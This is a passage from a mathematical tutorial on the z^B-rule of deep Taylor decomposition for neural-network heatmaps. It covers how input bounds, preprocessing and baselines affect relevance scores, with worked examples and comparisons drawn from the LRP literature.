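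The denominator could still be zero. None of the $q_{ij}$ is negative, so this happens only if all of them are zero, meaning every pixel with a nonzero weight already has its corner value. The pre-activation is then at its minimum over the box. If that minimum is zero or less, the neuron is off and has no relevance to divide. Montavon and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking four combinations of pixel value and weight.

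The sign of the pre-activation at the minimum corner also decides whether the Taylor expansion has an admissible root. For an active neuron, the box contains a root exactly when $z_j(c^{(j)}) \le 0$. If the pre-activation is positive at the corner, it is positive throughout the box, since the corner is where it is smallest. If it is zero or negative there, it must reach zero somewhere on the line from the image to the corner, because it starts out positive and changes continuously. The whole line lies in the box, as each pixel moves between two admissible values. The search therefore finds an admissible root whenever one exists. The length of the step confirms this. From the general formula,

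$$t = \frac{z_j(x)}{z_j(x) - z_j(c^{(j)})},$$

and for an active neuron with a positive denominator, $t$ is at most 1 exactly when the pre-activation at the corner is at most zero. At $t = 1$ the root is the corner itself.

Montavon and colleagues assume that $l_i \le 0$, $h_i \ge 0$ and $b_j \le 0$. The conditions on the bounds place the all-zero image inside the box, and the condition on the bias makes the neuron inactive there. The pre-activation at the corner cannot be higher than at the all-zero image, so it is at most zero too. These conditions are convenient because nobody has to look at the weights to check them, but they are stricter than necessary. The recoded neuron from above has a positive bias of 0.15. At its minimum corner, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the pre-activation is nevertheless

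$$-0.5 - 0.5 - 0.25 + 0.15 = -1.1,$$

so a root exists for every image that activates the neuron.

A heatmap can pass both formal tests even when the box contains no root and the Taylor argument therefore does not apply. Suppose brightnesses again range from 0 to 1, and the example neuron's bias is raised to 1.2. The pre-activation at the minimum corner, (0, 1, 0), is then 0.2, so the neuron is active on every possible image. For the image (0.8, 0.2, 0), the formula still divides the neuron's relevance of 1.8 into 0.9, 0.9 and 0. None of these scores is negative, and they have the right sum. But the root used to derive them is (−0.1, 1.1, 0), which lies outside the box because its first pixel is darker than black and its second is brighter than white.

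### Why a dark pixel can receive relevance

With the original bias of −0.1, the pre-activation at the corner (0, 1, 0) is −1.1. The fall from 0.5 to −1.1 is 1.6. Pixel 1 contributes 0.8 to it by dropping from 0.8 to 0, and pixel 2 contributes another 0.8 by rising from 0.2 to 1. Pixel 3 contributes nothing because it is already at 0. The neuron switches off after $0.5/1.6 = 0.3125$ of the way, at the root

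$$\tilde x = (0.55,\; 0.45,\; 0).$$

This is a possible image, and the relevances are (0.25, 0.25, 0). The recoded neuron gives the same relevances, because $x_i - l_i$ and $x_i - h_i$ do not change when the bounds shift with the pixels.

Pixel 2 is dark and has a negative weight. Its relevance was −0.167 under the z-rule and zero under the z⁺-rule. The $z^B$-rule gives it half of the total because the pixel could have been much brighter. At the root its value is 0.45, so part of the neuron's activation comes from the pixel being darker than that. The effect becomes clearer if pixel 2 takes other values while the rest of the image stays the same:

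| Value of pixel 2 | Relevance of the neuron | Pixels 1 and 2 under z⁺ | Pixels 1 and 2 under $z^B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0 | 0.311 and 0.389 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 | 0.171 and 0.129 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.067 and 0.033 |

Under the $z^B$-rule, pixel 2 receives more relevance the darker it is, and when it is completely black it receives more than pixel 1. The $z^+$-rule assigns no relevance to a pixel with the value zero, whatever its weight.

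This matters for neurons that detect edges, which have positive weights on one side of the edge and negative weights on the other. They respond to the contrast, so the dark side contributes as much to the detection as the bright side. Montavon and colleagues show a photograph of a volcano for which the relevance lies on both sides of the mountain's outline. They regard this as consistent with the fact that a network needs both sides to detect an edge. (The heatmap comes from deep ImageNet networks, with the $z^B$-rule only in the first layer.)

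Under the $z^B$-rule, a black pixel receives no relevance from a neuron that gives it a positive weight, because the pixel already has its corner value. The same is true of a white pixel with a negative weight. All other pixels with a nonzero weight receive some relevance from an active neuron, so the rule tends to spread relevance widely.

The $z^B$-rule also has an advantage over the z-rule when a neuron is barely active. In the example, with pixel 2 at 0.69, the neuron's relevance is only 0.01. The z-rule's shares were about 0.073 and −0.063, while the $z^B$-rule's are about 0.007 and 0.003. Since the $z^B$-rule's shares are non-negative and add up to the neuron's relevance, no share can exceed that relevance.

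In the example, the $z^B$ root happens to be the nearest root in the box, but this is not always so. For the image (0.9, 0.4, 0), the $z^B$-rule gives the root (0.66, 0.56, 0) and assigns relevances of 0.24 and 0.16 to the first two pixels. The nearest root in the box is (0.7, 0.6, 0), which would give them 0.2 each. As with the z⁺-rule, Montavon and colleagues accept a root that may not be the nearest to get a closed formula.

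An admissible root also does not have to look like an image from the data. The bounds apply to each pixel separately, and the minimum corner is a pattern of extreme values that depends only on the signs of the neuron's weights. Moving towards it can produce unrealistic images. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, propose learning the search direction from the data instead, using regression to estimate how each input varies with the neuron's pre-activation. The user must still choose the root point, which *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists as one of two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition.

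Kindermans and colleagues did not include the $z^B$-rule in their small test on handwritten digits, but their learned directions often put more relevance on the black regions beside a digit than on the digit itself. For a handwritten 4, the gap between the two upright strokes at the top was important, which makes sense because closing it would turn the 4 into a 9. So the $z^B$-rule is not the only method that puts relevance on black pixels, and such relevance is not necessarily a mistake.

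### The experiment with pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the $z^B$-rule on the same one-layer network as the w²-rule. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, in images 28 pixels high and 56 wide. Black had the value −0.5 and white 1.5, and these values were also the rule's bounds. The z⁺-rule would have been unsuitable because the black background has only negative inputs.

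Training minimised the squared error over 300,000 steps of 20 images each and included shifted copies of the digits. Because the target scores were fixed at 100 and 0, all positive examples have roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute and negative examples have almost none. Because the biases could not become positive, the bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 guarantee that every active neuron has a root in the box.

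Montavon and colleagues compared four methods. To check conservation, they plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the score for many images. A conservative method puts all points on the diagonal. To check positivity, they counted how often each pixel relevance value occurred.

| Method | Do the relevances sum to the score? | Are they positive? | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
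| Sensitivity analysis | No | Yes | Uneven and incomplete, with much relevance at the empty border |
| Nearest-root Taylor expansion | No, a large part is missing | Mostly | Selective, but not fully complete |
| w²-rule | Yes | Yes | Like the nearest-root heatmaps, but blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits |
| $z^B$-rule | Yes | Yes | Blurred, but complete and well aligned with the digits |

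All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit that the network had to detect. The plots confirm conservation and positivity for the w²-rule and the $z^B$-rule, as already proved. This is a useful check on the implementation, but it cannot show which of the two rules gives the better explanation. The plots are more informative for the nearest-root expansion, since there is no proof that its relevances add up to the score.

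The formulas suggest why the $z^B$ heatmaps follow the digits more closely. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white. For an exactly white pixel, $q_{ij}$ is $2w_{ij}$ if the weight is positive and zero if it is negative. For an exactly black pixel, $q_{ij}$ is zero if the weight is positive and $2|w_{ij}|$ if it is negative. White pixels therefore receive relevance only through positive weights, and black pixels only through negative ones. The w²-rule divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of their sign or the pixel's colour.

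The heatmaps are not sharp despite the match between sign and colour, because the many black pixels around a digit still receive relevance where the weights are negative. This fits Montavon and colleagues' finding that the $z^B$-rule spread relevance over more pixels than the nearest-root method and produced fewer very large scores.

When applied to the same network, the older LRP rules left negative relevance in the black areas or some relevance on the distractor under some parameter settings. The negative values probably come from how the pixels are coded. A black pixel has the value −0.5, so its product $x_i w_{ij}$ with a positive weight is negative, even though the pixel is only empty background. The $z^B$-rule measures the pixel from its lower bound instead of from zero, so a black pixel receives no relevance through a positive weight.

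Montavon and colleagues judged that the $z^B$ heatmaps looked better by visually comparing examples, without scoring how well the relevance lined up with the digits. They could have computed such a score by adding up each method's relevance in the half of each image known to contain the digit to detect. Their other measurements cannot replace this score, because a uniformly grey heatmap with the right sum would also have passed both tests.

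## How does the choice of bounds change the heatmap?

In the experiment with pairs of digits, the bounds −0.5 and 1.5 were the values of black and white. The user has to supply the bounds, and the $z^B$-rule returns a heatmap for almost any pair of numbers. The algebra and worked numbers below are derived here from the rule's formula, while the experiments and library examples come from the sources named with them.

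The bounds affect only the last step, which passes relevance from the first layer of neurons to the pixels. Each of these neurons already has its relevance $R_j$ by then, and the bounds change only how that amount is divided among the pixels the neuron receives. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* lists the layers of VGG-11, an image classifier in which each first-layer neuron receives a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels. As long as the bounds enclose the data, changing them moves relevance by at most two pixels in each direction. In the digit network, every first-layer neuron receives the whole image, so the bounds can move relevance from one end of the image to the other.

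### Widening the box

It helps to describe the box by its centre and its half-width instead of its two ends. Let $m_i = (l_i + h_i)/2$ be the middle of pixel $i$'s range and $s_i = (h_i - l_i)/2$ half its length. The numerator of the $z^B$-rule then becomes

$$q_{ij} = s_i\,|w_{ij}| + (x_i - m_i)\,w_{ij}.$$

The first term depends only on the weight and the size of the box, while the second depends on the image because it includes the pixel's distance from mid-grey. For a pixel inside the box, $|x_i - m_i|$ is at most $s_i$, so the second term can cancel the first but never exceed it in magnitude.

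The example neuron has weights (1, −1, 0.5), a bias of −0.1 and a relevance of 0.5 for the image (0.8, 0.2, 0). The same two bounds apply to all three pixels in this table:

| Bounds | $q_{ij}$ | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| −1 and 1 | (1.8, 0.8, 0.5) | (0.510, 0.329, −0.161) | (0.290, 0.129, 0.081) |
| −3 and 3 | (3.8, 2.8, 1.5) | (0.565, 0.373, −0.185) | (0.235, 0.173, 0.093) |
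| −100 and 100 | (100.8, 99.8, 50) | (0.599, 0.399, −0.200) | (0.201, 0.199, 0.100) |

Pixel 3 is black and has a positive weight, so with the correct bounds it receives no relevance. Every other row allows values darker than black, so the pixel receives relevance for being brighter than those values. The root points in these rows are not possible images because pixel 3 is darker than black in them.

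The relevances in the last row are close to a limit. Give all pixels the same half-width $s$, keep the centres fixed, and let $s$ grow. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $s$ gives

$$\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} = \frac{|w_{ij}| + (x_i - m_i)\,w_{ij}/s}{\sum_{i'} \big(|w_{i'j}| + (x_{i'} - m_{i'})\,w_{i'j}/s\big)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'j}|}.$$

As the box widens, the terms with pixel values vanish. The example neuron has absolute weights 1, 1 and 0.5, so the relevances tend to (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). In an extremely wide box, every pixel, black or white, is practically at the centre, so the neuron divides its relevance in the same ratio for every image. Only the amount $R_j$ still depends on the image, as under the w²-rule.

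The division approaches this limit gradually as the bounds widen. With bounds of 0 and 1, the first terms of the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1.25 and the second terms to 0.35, so about 78% of the denominator does not depend on the image. With bounds of −3 and 3, the share is 93%. Even correct bounds therefore give the same division as infinite bounds wherever an image is mid-grey. The pixel values affect the division most where pixels are close to black or white, as in the handwritten digits.

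In the limit of infinitely wide bounds, the $z^B$-rule uses the root that minimizes the largest change in any single pixel, whereas the w²-rule uses the nearest root in Euclidean distance. For the example neuron, the limiting root is (0.6, 0.4, −0.2), which changes every pixel by 0.2. Every other root also changes at least one pixel by 0.2 or more, because the pre-activation has to fall by 0.5, and if no pixel changes by more than $\delta$, it falls by at most $\delta \sum_i |w_{ij}| = 2.5\,\delta$.

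### Widening only one side

In the table, pixel 1's relevance first rises from 0.25 to 0.290 instead of moving steadily towards its limit. This happens because changing the bounds from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) lowers only the lower bound. The lower bound matters for pixels with positive weights and the upper bound for pixels with negative weights, so widening one side can raise the relevance of only one group.

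For a general statement, let the lower bound be $-\alpha s$ and the upper bound $\beta s$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed and not negative. As $s$ grows, the shares tend to

$$\frac{\alpha\, w_{ij}^+ + \beta\, |w_{ij}^-|}{\sum_{i'} \big(\alpha\, w_{i'j}^+ + \beta\, |w_{i'j}^-|\big)},$$

provided that the denominator is not zero. With $\alpha = \beta$ this is the earlier limit. If only the upper bound grows, $\alpha$ is zero and the pixels with negative weights end up with all the relevance. If only the lower bound falls, everything goes to the pixels with positive weights, and the example neuron's relevances tend to (0.333, 0, 0.167). A neuron without any negative weights is the exception. The upper bound does not appear in its formula at all, so nobody can get it wrong.

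### Bounds in the wrong units

One-sided widening can easily happen by accident. Image files usually store brightness from 0 to 255, while many networks receive values from 0 to 1. Someone who divides the pixels by 255 but enters 0 and 255 as bounds sets the upper bound 255 times too high. The first row of the next table shows the result, followed by three other mistakes. For the last row, the neuron's weights are divided by 255 so that it responds to the larger pixel values as before.

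| Image as the network receives it | Actual range | Bounds entered | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 and 255 | (0.002, 0.498, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 and 0.1 | (0.571, −0.071, 0) |
| (0.3, −0.3, −0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 and 1 | (0.111, 0.481, −0.093) |
| (204, 51, 0) | 0 to 255 | 0 and 1 | (0.662, −0.162, 0) |

The correct answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0) in every row. Each of the four wrong answers also adds up to 0.5, because each neuron's fractions add up to one whatever the bounds are. So checking that relevance is conserved cannot reveal any of these mistakes.

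Checking for negative scores detects three of them, in the second, third and fourth rows. In each, some pixel is below the lower bound and has a positive weight, or is above the upper bound and has a negative weight, so its share is negative. If the first-layer neurons all have non-negative relevance, a negative pixel score under the $z^B$-rule means that the bounds exclude part of the image. The bounds can also do so without producing a negative score, because a pixel above the upper bound causes no negative share if its weight is positive.

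The last row is very close to the z-rule's result, (0.667, −0.167, 0), because bounds of 0 and 1 are practically zero compared with pixel values in the hundreds. When both bounds are zero, $q_{ij}$ is $x_i w_{ij}$, as in the z-rule. A user who forgets to rescale the bounds may therefore get nearly the same heatmap as the z-rule would give.

The first mistake is the hardest to notice because the scores are non-negative and have the right sum. Even the root point, (0.798, 0.698, 0), is a possible image. Almost the only difference from the original is that pixel 2 is much brighter. The Taylor argument does not rule out this root, even though a wrong number determined the search direction. On a photograph, the error should be visible at the edges of objects, where nearly all the relevance would go to the dark side instead of to both sides.

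Bounds that exclude the data can also produce very large scores. With bounds of 1.1 and 1.2, the original image gives the numerators −0.3, 1 and −0.55. These nearly cancel, so dividing by their sum of 0.15 turns a relevance of 0.5 into scores of −1, 3.33 and −1.83. For this neuron, this happens only when the box lies above the data. For a neuron whose weights have a negative sum, a narrow box below the data can have the same effect.

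A remark by a developer of the heatmap library Zennit may refer to this problem. Rodrigo, in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, had reported heatmaps in which all visible relevance was concentrated in a few spots. The developer replied that he had seen the same instability when users set the bounds of the $z^B$-rule much lower than the actual bounds of the data. The formula confirms this if both bounds are too low. If only the lower one is, the box still contains every pixel, and each share stays between zero and the relevance of the neuron. The heatmap would then be distorted but not unstable. (Rodrigo's own code had the right bounds, and the discussion traced his problem to the rules in higher layers.)

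### Bounds after preprocessing

Networks for photographs rarely receive brightnesses between 0 and 1. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet subtracts the average of each colour channel over the dataset and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The bounds have to go through the same calculation. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a channel, black becomes $(0 - \mu)/\sigma$ and white becomes $(1 - \mu)/\sigma$. Zennit's tutorial obtains the bounds in just this way, by applying the image's own normalisation to the values 0 and 1. With the mean and deviation it uses, they are:

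| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Brightnesses that −3 and 3 stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 | −0.20 to 1.17 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 | −0.22 to 1.13 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 | −0.27 to 1.08 |

The last column is included because some examples use bounds of −3 and 3 for all channels, including one in the *API Reference* for RelevancePropagation.jl, a library for the Julia programming language. These bounds enclose every possible pixel, so they cannot cause negative shares or instability. But they allow brightnesses below black and above white, by different amounts in each channel.

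If the example neuron's three inputs are red values, setting the bounds to −3 and 3 after normalisation changes their relevances from (0.25, 0.25, 0) to (0.241, 0.234, 0.024). The black pixel now gets about 5% of the relevance. It would get more in the blue channel, because normalised black is 1.20 above −3 there but only 0.88 above it in red. A black pixel's three colour values therefore receive different amounts of relevance even when their weights are equal and positive, and nothing in the image or the network justifies the difference. These errors are small compared with those in the previous table, and using exact bounds avoids them with one extra line of code.

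The SignXAI library's guide, *PyTorch Implementation*, has an example with bounds of −123.68 and 151.061. These look like bounds for pixels that run from 0 to 255 and have had their channel means subtracted but not been divided. If so, −123.68 is black in the red channel, 151.061 is white in the blue channel, and the pair is the narrowest single range that contains all three channels. These bounds suit only that kind of preprocessing. Applied to pixels between 0 and 1, they would give the example neuron's inputs relevances of 0.185, 0.224 and 0.092, which are almost the values for infinite bounds.

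RelevancePropagation.jl advises setting the parameters to the lower and upper bounds of the input features, such as 0 and 1 for raw images, and also accepts a separate pair for each feature. It doesn't specify whether the bounds should be the range of values a pixel could have or the range it has in the data. These ranges differ most for pixels that hardly vary, such as those at the borders of handwritten digit images, which are nearly always black.

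A black border pixel can receive relevance through negative weights if the bounds are the theoretical range, but it receives none if they are its observed range and the pixel is black in every image. In the example, if pixel 2 never exceeds 0.4 in the data, setting its upper bound to 0.4 changes the relevances to (0.4, 0.1, 0). If pixel 2 were always 0.2, both its bounds would be 0.2 and the relevances would be (0.5, 0, 0), as under the z⁺-rule.

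Montavon and colleagues define the bounds as the smallest and largest admissible pixel values, which favours the theoretical range. The observed range has some justification, since a pixel's darkness is weak evidence if that pixel is always dark. But a trained network responds to any input, and an unusual image with a bright border would fall outside the observed bounds and could receive negative relevance. Using the minimum and maximum of the image being explained avoids this, but the bounds then differ between images, so the same pixel value can receive relevance in one image and none in another. The theoretical range avoids both problems.

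### Shifting the inputs and the bounds together

Whether black is coded as 0, −0.5 or −2.12 makes no difference to what the network can learn, so it arguably should not influence the heatmap. As the neuron recoded to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 showed, the $z^B$-rule meets this requirement for a pure shift if the bounds shift too. It also does so when preprocessing rescales the pixels. To prove this, replace every input by $x_i' = (x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ with $\sigma_i > 0$, and compensate in the first layer:

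$$w_{ij}' = \sigma_i w_{ij}, \qquad b_j' = b_j + \sum_i \mu_i w_{ij}.$$

All pre-activations then stay the same, and so do the activations and relevances in every layer above. The bounds become $l_i' = (l_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ and $h_i' = (h_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. The mean cancels in the differences, which leaves $x_i' - l_i' = (x_i - l_i)/\sigma_i$, and likewise for the upper bound. The factor $\sigma_i$ in the new weight cancels the division, so

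$$q_{ij}' = \frac{x_i - l_i}{\sigma_i}\,\sigma_i w_{ij}^+ + \frac{x_i - h_i}{\sigma_i}\,\sigma_i w_{ij}^- = q_{ij}.$$

A pure shift is the special case with all $\sigma_i = 1$. (A convolutional layer that pads the edges of the image with zeros needs a further adjustment, because the padding has to shift too.)

Subtracting $\mu_i$ from each pixel changes the z-rule's numerator from $x_i w_{ij}$ to $(x_i - \mu_i) w_{ij}$, and the rule has no bounds that could shift to offset this. Suppose the example's pixels range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The image becomes (−0.2, −0.8, −1) and the bias becomes 0.4. The pre-activation remains 0.5, but the z-rule's relevances change from (0.667, −0.167, 0) to (−1, 4, −2.5). The $z^B$-rule with bounds of −1 and 0 still gives (0.25, 0.25, 0).

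In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether heatmaps change when the pixel values are shifted. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network with the same weights, but with biases adjusted for digits coded from −1 to 0. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy and identical gradients. A method that produces the same heatmap for both satisfies what they call input invariance.

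Plain gradients passed the test, but gradient times input and deep Taylor decomposition with the z-rule failed. PatternAttribution, another version of deep Taylor decomposition, passed because it takes the search direction from the covariance between the inputs and the neuron's output, which does not change when a constant is added to the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues did not include the $z^B$-rule, but the proof above shows that it would have passed with bounds of 0 and 1 for the first network and −1 and 0 for the second.

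They also shifted each pixel by a different amount, choosing the shifts to form a hand-drawn cat. Several methods, including the z-rule, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution was not affected. The $z^B$-rule would resist this manipulation only if every pixel had its own bounds. The proof allows a different $\mu_i$ for each pixel, provided that the pixel's bounds also shift by $\mu_i$.

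Using the lowest and highest values across all the shifted data as the bounds for every pixel would instead make the cat reappear in the heatmap. If the three pixels in the example are shifted by −0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, the relevances remain (0.25, 0.25, 0) with individual bounds. With bounds of −0.3 and 1.3 for every pixel, they become (0.16, 0.28, 0.06), although the pre-activation is the same as before.

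A heatmap can pass the input invariance test and still be wrong. The w²-rule passes without any bounds because it divides a neuron's relevance using only the weights, which don't change when the inputs are shifted, and not the pixel values. Input invariance protects against only one kind of arbitrary result. The $z^B$-rule passes because the user supplies the pixel values for black and white as bounds, and the user can get these wrong.

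### Bounds as baselines

Choosing bounds is like choosing the reference image, or baseline, from which integrated gradients starts averaging the gradient. For a single ReLU neuron, the connection between deep Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients is exact.

Take the neuron's minimum corner $c^{(j)}$ as the baseline, and assume that the neuron is off there. Along the line to the image, the gradient is zero until the neuron switches on and $w_{ij}$ from then on. The active part makes up the fraction $t = R_j / \sum_{i'} q_{i'j}$ of the line, which is the step length from the derivation of the $z^B$-rule. Integrated gradients therefore assigns input $i$

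$$(x_i - c_i^{(j)})\; w_{ij}\; t = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

which is its share under the $z^B$-rule. Other baselines lead to other rules. An all-zero image gives the z-rule if the neuron is off there. The two bounds are thus two baseline values for each pixel, and the sign of the weight decides which one a neuron uses.

Over a whole network, the methods differ because integrated gradients compares the image with one baseline for all neurons, while the $z^B$-rule gives each first-layer neuron its own baseline. For example, the $z^B$-rule can assign relevance to a black pixel, but integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline.

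Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients passed their first test with a black baseline but not with an all-zero one. The two baselines are the same image in the first network, but in the second, zero stands for white. The method also failed with the black baseline under their second shift, a checkerboard pattern, because they had defined that baseline as a uniform image with the lowest value in the data. Using one pair of bounds for all pixels would have the same weakness.

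Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, measured how much a baseline can matter. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 coloured objects on a grey surface. For questions about one object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, they computed the relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of the relevance that lay on that object. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a uniform baseline in the average colour of the images, but only 0.27 with a black one. The grey background differs from black everywhere, so it can receive relevance when the baseline is black.

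How the pixels are coded can also affect such scores. Arras and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1, and gradient times input did slightly worse than the gradient alone. They expect that centring the data around zero would have improved it, because background pixels would then have been close to zero and received almost no relevance. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on a preprocessing choice unrelated to how the network works.

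### How the alternatives for the first layer compare

A third option besides the $z^B$-rule and the w²-rule is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\,R_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of inputs of neuron $j$ and the sum includes only neurons connected to input $i$. It needs no bounds. The example neuron gives each pixel 0.167. RelevancePropagation.jl describes it as the w²-rule with all weights set to one.

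With infinitely wide bounds, the $z^B$-rule ignores pixel values and divides relevance in proportion to $|w_{ij}|^1$. This places it between the flat rule, which uses $|w_{ij}|^0$, and the w²-rule, which uses $|w_{ij}|^2$. Both are simpler rules that ignore pixel values and need no bounds. In the example neuron, pixel 3 has the smallest weight and receives relevance of 0.167 under the flat rule, 0.1 under the $z^B$-rule with these bounds, and 0.056 under the w²-rule.

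The flat rule has the weakest connection to the Taylor argument. In the general propagation rule, equal shares require a search direction of $v_i = 1/w_{ij}$, so the pixels with the smallest weights in magnitude would have to change the most. The corresponding root for the example neuron is (0.633, 0.367, −0.333). If a weight is zero, no such direction exists, but the flat rule still gives that pixel an equal share.

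*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of heatmap methods for geoscience, explains that the user can adjust the heatmap's resolution by applying the flat rule to the input layer alone or to several of the lowest layers. The heatmap then shows which patch was relevant, but not which pixels inside it were. The paper adds the flat rule to a combination that it credits to Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), which uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

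Arras and colleagues compared first-layer rules by measurement. They tried the $z^B$-rule, the w²-rule and the flat rule on the input layer, in combination with several rules for the layers above. The best combination was the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers and the $z^B$-rule at the input, which is the configuration that deep Taylor decomposition prescribes. They also report the results for the z⁺-rule in every layer, including the first. These are the average relevance mass accuracies for questions that the network answered correctly:

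| Questions | $z^B$-rule at the input | z⁺-rule at the input |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Answered with very high confidence | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| About objects of more than 1,000 pixels | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Both rules are valid here because the pixels range from 0 to 1, so the comparison with the z⁺-rule is fair. The gap between them is narrower for large objects. We would expect this if the first-layer rule mostly moves relevance over short distances, because such moves carry less relevance across the outline of a large object.

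There is reason for some caution about these figures. Arras and colleagues selected the best variant of each method on the same questions that they used to score it, so the $z^B$-rule's score benefited from that selection. For this measure they also mostly squared the relevances when combining the colour channels, which gives more influence to a few high scores. Relevance just outside an object counts as an error, even if the network detected the contrast with the background. The $z^B$-rule still came first, although it puts relevance on both sides of an edge.

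*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes a more general way to make such choices. It tests different LRP parameter settings against several measures of explanation quality and shows that the settings affect the results. Such a search could include the bounds. Arras and colleagues varied the rule but not the bounds, so their figures do not show how much loose bounds such as −3 and 3 worsen the heatmap in practice. Repeating their measurement with wider and wider bounds would test this. If the $z^B$-rule's advantage comes from the pixel values, its score should fall towards those of the flat rule and the w²-rule as the bounds widen.

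## How is relevance carried through many layers?

The rules derived so far assume that a neuron's relevance is a known and simple function of its inputs. This was true in the one-layer network because the output was the sum of the activations, so each neuron's relevance equalled its activation. When a second layer of ReLU neurons is added between the first layer and the output, this equality no longer holds for the first layer. A first-layer neuron's relevance is then the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons above it. Each share depends on the neuron's own activation, the activations of its neighbours, and the relevance of the neuron above.

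The relevance is still a function of the activations in the layer below. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that these activations determine both the forward pass up to the score and the backward pass that brings relevance back down. But because the function contains both passes, searching for its root would bring back the problems of expanding the whole network at once.

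Montavon and colleagues therefore expand an approximation, which they call a relevance model. It estimates the relevance of a neuron from the activations of a lower layer. They give it the structure of the one-layer network, so that the w²-, z⁺- and $z^B$-rules apply without a new derivation. They propose two such models, only one of which needs training.

### A trained model of the relevance

The deep networks in the paper alternate two kinds of layer. A detection layer consists of ReLU neurons that respond to patterns. In the pooling layer above it, each neuron combines a group of detection neurons into one number, such as their sum or their maximum. Let $k$ be a pooling neuron, and let $x_i$ be the inputs of the detection layer below it. The "min-max" model estimates the relevance $R_k$ with a new set of ReLU units:

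$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + u_j\Big), \qquad \hat R_k = \sum_j y_j.$$

The bias $u_j$ depends on the relevance that the method has already assigned higher up:

$$u_j = \min\Big(0,\; \sum_m R_m v_{mj} + g_j\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the detection neurons of the next layer up and $g_j$ is a constant.

Because of the minimum, this bias is never positive, so it can only reduce a unit's output. Suppose the inputs contribute 2 to a unit and $g_j$ is −3. If the neurons above have no relevance, the bias is −3 and the unit stays off. If the terms $R_m v_{mj}$ add up to 2, the bias is −1 and the output is 1. If they add up to 5, the bias is zero and the output is 2. To be active, a unit therefore needs both a matching pattern in its input and some relevance in the neurons above that fits the pattern. Montavon and colleagues consider this second condition necessary for the small parts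 of a heatmap to fit together.

Training adjusts $v_{ij}$, $v_{mj}$ and $g_j$ to minimise the average of $(\hat R_k - R_k)^2$ over the data. The units then replace the neurons in the one-layer network. One of the earlier rules distributes each unit's relevance, $R_j = y_j$, among its inputs, with $v_{ij}$ instead of $w_{ij}$. The restriction to non-positive biases holds automatically. The expansion must treat $u_j$ as a constant, although it depends weakly on the inputs through the relevances $R_m$.

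The relevances that reach the layer below add up to the estimate $\hat R_k$, not to the true relevance $R_k$. If the estimate is 1.9 and the true relevance is 2, 0.1 is lost, so conservation is only as accurate as the estimate. Training the model that produces the estimate is also a non-convex problem, and two runs may produce different models and different heatmaps. A large network would need many such models, and training them would add to the weeks or months that training the network may have taken.

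### Relevance as activation times a constant

The training-free model starts from a neuron $k$ whose relevance came from a z⁺ step in the layer above:

$$R_k = \sum_m \frac{a_k w_{km}^+}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'm}^+}\, R_m.$$

The activation $a_k$ appears in every term of the outer sum, so it can move in front:

$$R_k = a_k\, d_k, \qquad d_k = \sum_m \frac{w_{km}^+ R_m}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'm}^+}.$$

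The top-down term $d_k$ measures how much relevance the neuron receives per unit of activation.

The next step relates $a_k$ to the detection neurons that it pools. Under sum-pooling, $a_k = \sum_j a_j$. For other kinds of pooling, write

$$a_k = c_k \sum_j a_j,$$

where the pooling ratio $c_k$ is the pooled value divided by the sum. If a max-pooling neuron receives activations of 3 and 1, its value is 3, the sum is 4 and the ratio is 0.75. The relevance is then

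$$R_k = c_k\, d_k \sum_j a_j.$$

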